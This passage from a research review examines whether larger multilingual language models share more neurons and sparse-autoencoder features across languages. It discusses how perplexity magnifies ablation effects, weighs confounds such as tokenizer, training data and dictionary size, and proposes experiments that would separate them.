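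Perplexity can make such differences look enormous, because it is the exponential of the average prediction loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, and removing exclusive neurons raises it to 4 while removing the same number of shared neurons raises it to 10. Removing the shared neurons increases the loss four times as much as removing the exclusive ones, but it increases perplexity more than 460 times as much. The shared neurons may also matter for reasons unrelated to meaning, since removing neurons that every sentence depends on would damage the model in any language.

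The researchers then tested whether the scores predict which neurons are worth training further. On multilingual maths problems, training the shared neurons helped most in the 3B model, with an average gain of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive ones. In the 1B model, the exclusive neurons gave the larger gain, 4.2 points against 3.1. Training exclusive neurons also worked well in the 8B model, adding 4.0 points. The benefit of training shared neurons did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

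Other evidence from neurons points towards more sharing in larger models. Inaba and colleagues cite *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2025), which found that multilingual understanding increased with model size and as training progressed.

### Separating size from the rest

No comparison holds everything except size fixed, but each of the usual alternatives to size has some evidence of its own:

| What may change with size | Size comparisons that hold it fixed | Evidence of its separate effect |
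|---|---|---|
| Amount of training text | Inaba and colleagues | The share of mixed features fell and then rose during training |
| Language mixture | Inaba and colleagues | Harrasse and colleagues found the same layer pattern with 20% and 90% English |
| Tokenizer | Inaba and colleagues, Karne, *Qwen-Scope* | Von Rad and colleagues found higher similarity in early layers with tokenizers for fewer languages |
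| Depth | None | The 4-layer and 12-layer models differed, but so did their training text |
| Model generation | Inaba and colleagues, Karne, *Qwen-Scope* | Chen and colleagues found more shared neurons in newer models of similar size |
| Dictionary size | Inaba and colleagues, Karne | Overlap in Gemma 3 27B fell when Karne used a larger dictionary |

The LLM-jp comparison has the most controls, and it found more bilingual features in the middle layers of the larger model. Its main weaknesses are that it used only one dictionary size and no translated texts. Running parallel English and Japanese texts through the existing dictionaries would give a Jaccard overlap for all five models, with a baseline from unrelated texts.

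The Gemma and Qwen comparisons each use models of different sizes from the same family, but those models may still have been trained differently. Developers often train the larger models in a family on more text. Differences between families can be even larger, as Bogdanov and Huang found with Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. A plot of feature sharing against parameter count for models from several families could therefore show a rise or fall that has little to do with size.

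The effect of depth is the hardest to isolate, because developers normally add layers and widen the residual stream at the same time. Comparing layers at the same relative depth lines up the curves but does not remove the effect of having more layers. To measure that effect, researchers would need to train models on the same text with the same number of parameters but different shapes, for example one with 12 wide layers and one with 24 narrower ones.

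As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cross-language comparison that tests several dictionary sizes at each of several model sizes. *Qwen-Scope* enlarges the dictionary along with the model, so its comparison cannot separate their effects. Karne measured the 1B, 12B and 27B Gemma models with 16,384 features per layer, and the 27B model also with about 262,000. Measuring the 1B and 12B models with the larger dictionaries too would show whether any difference between the models depends on dictionary size.
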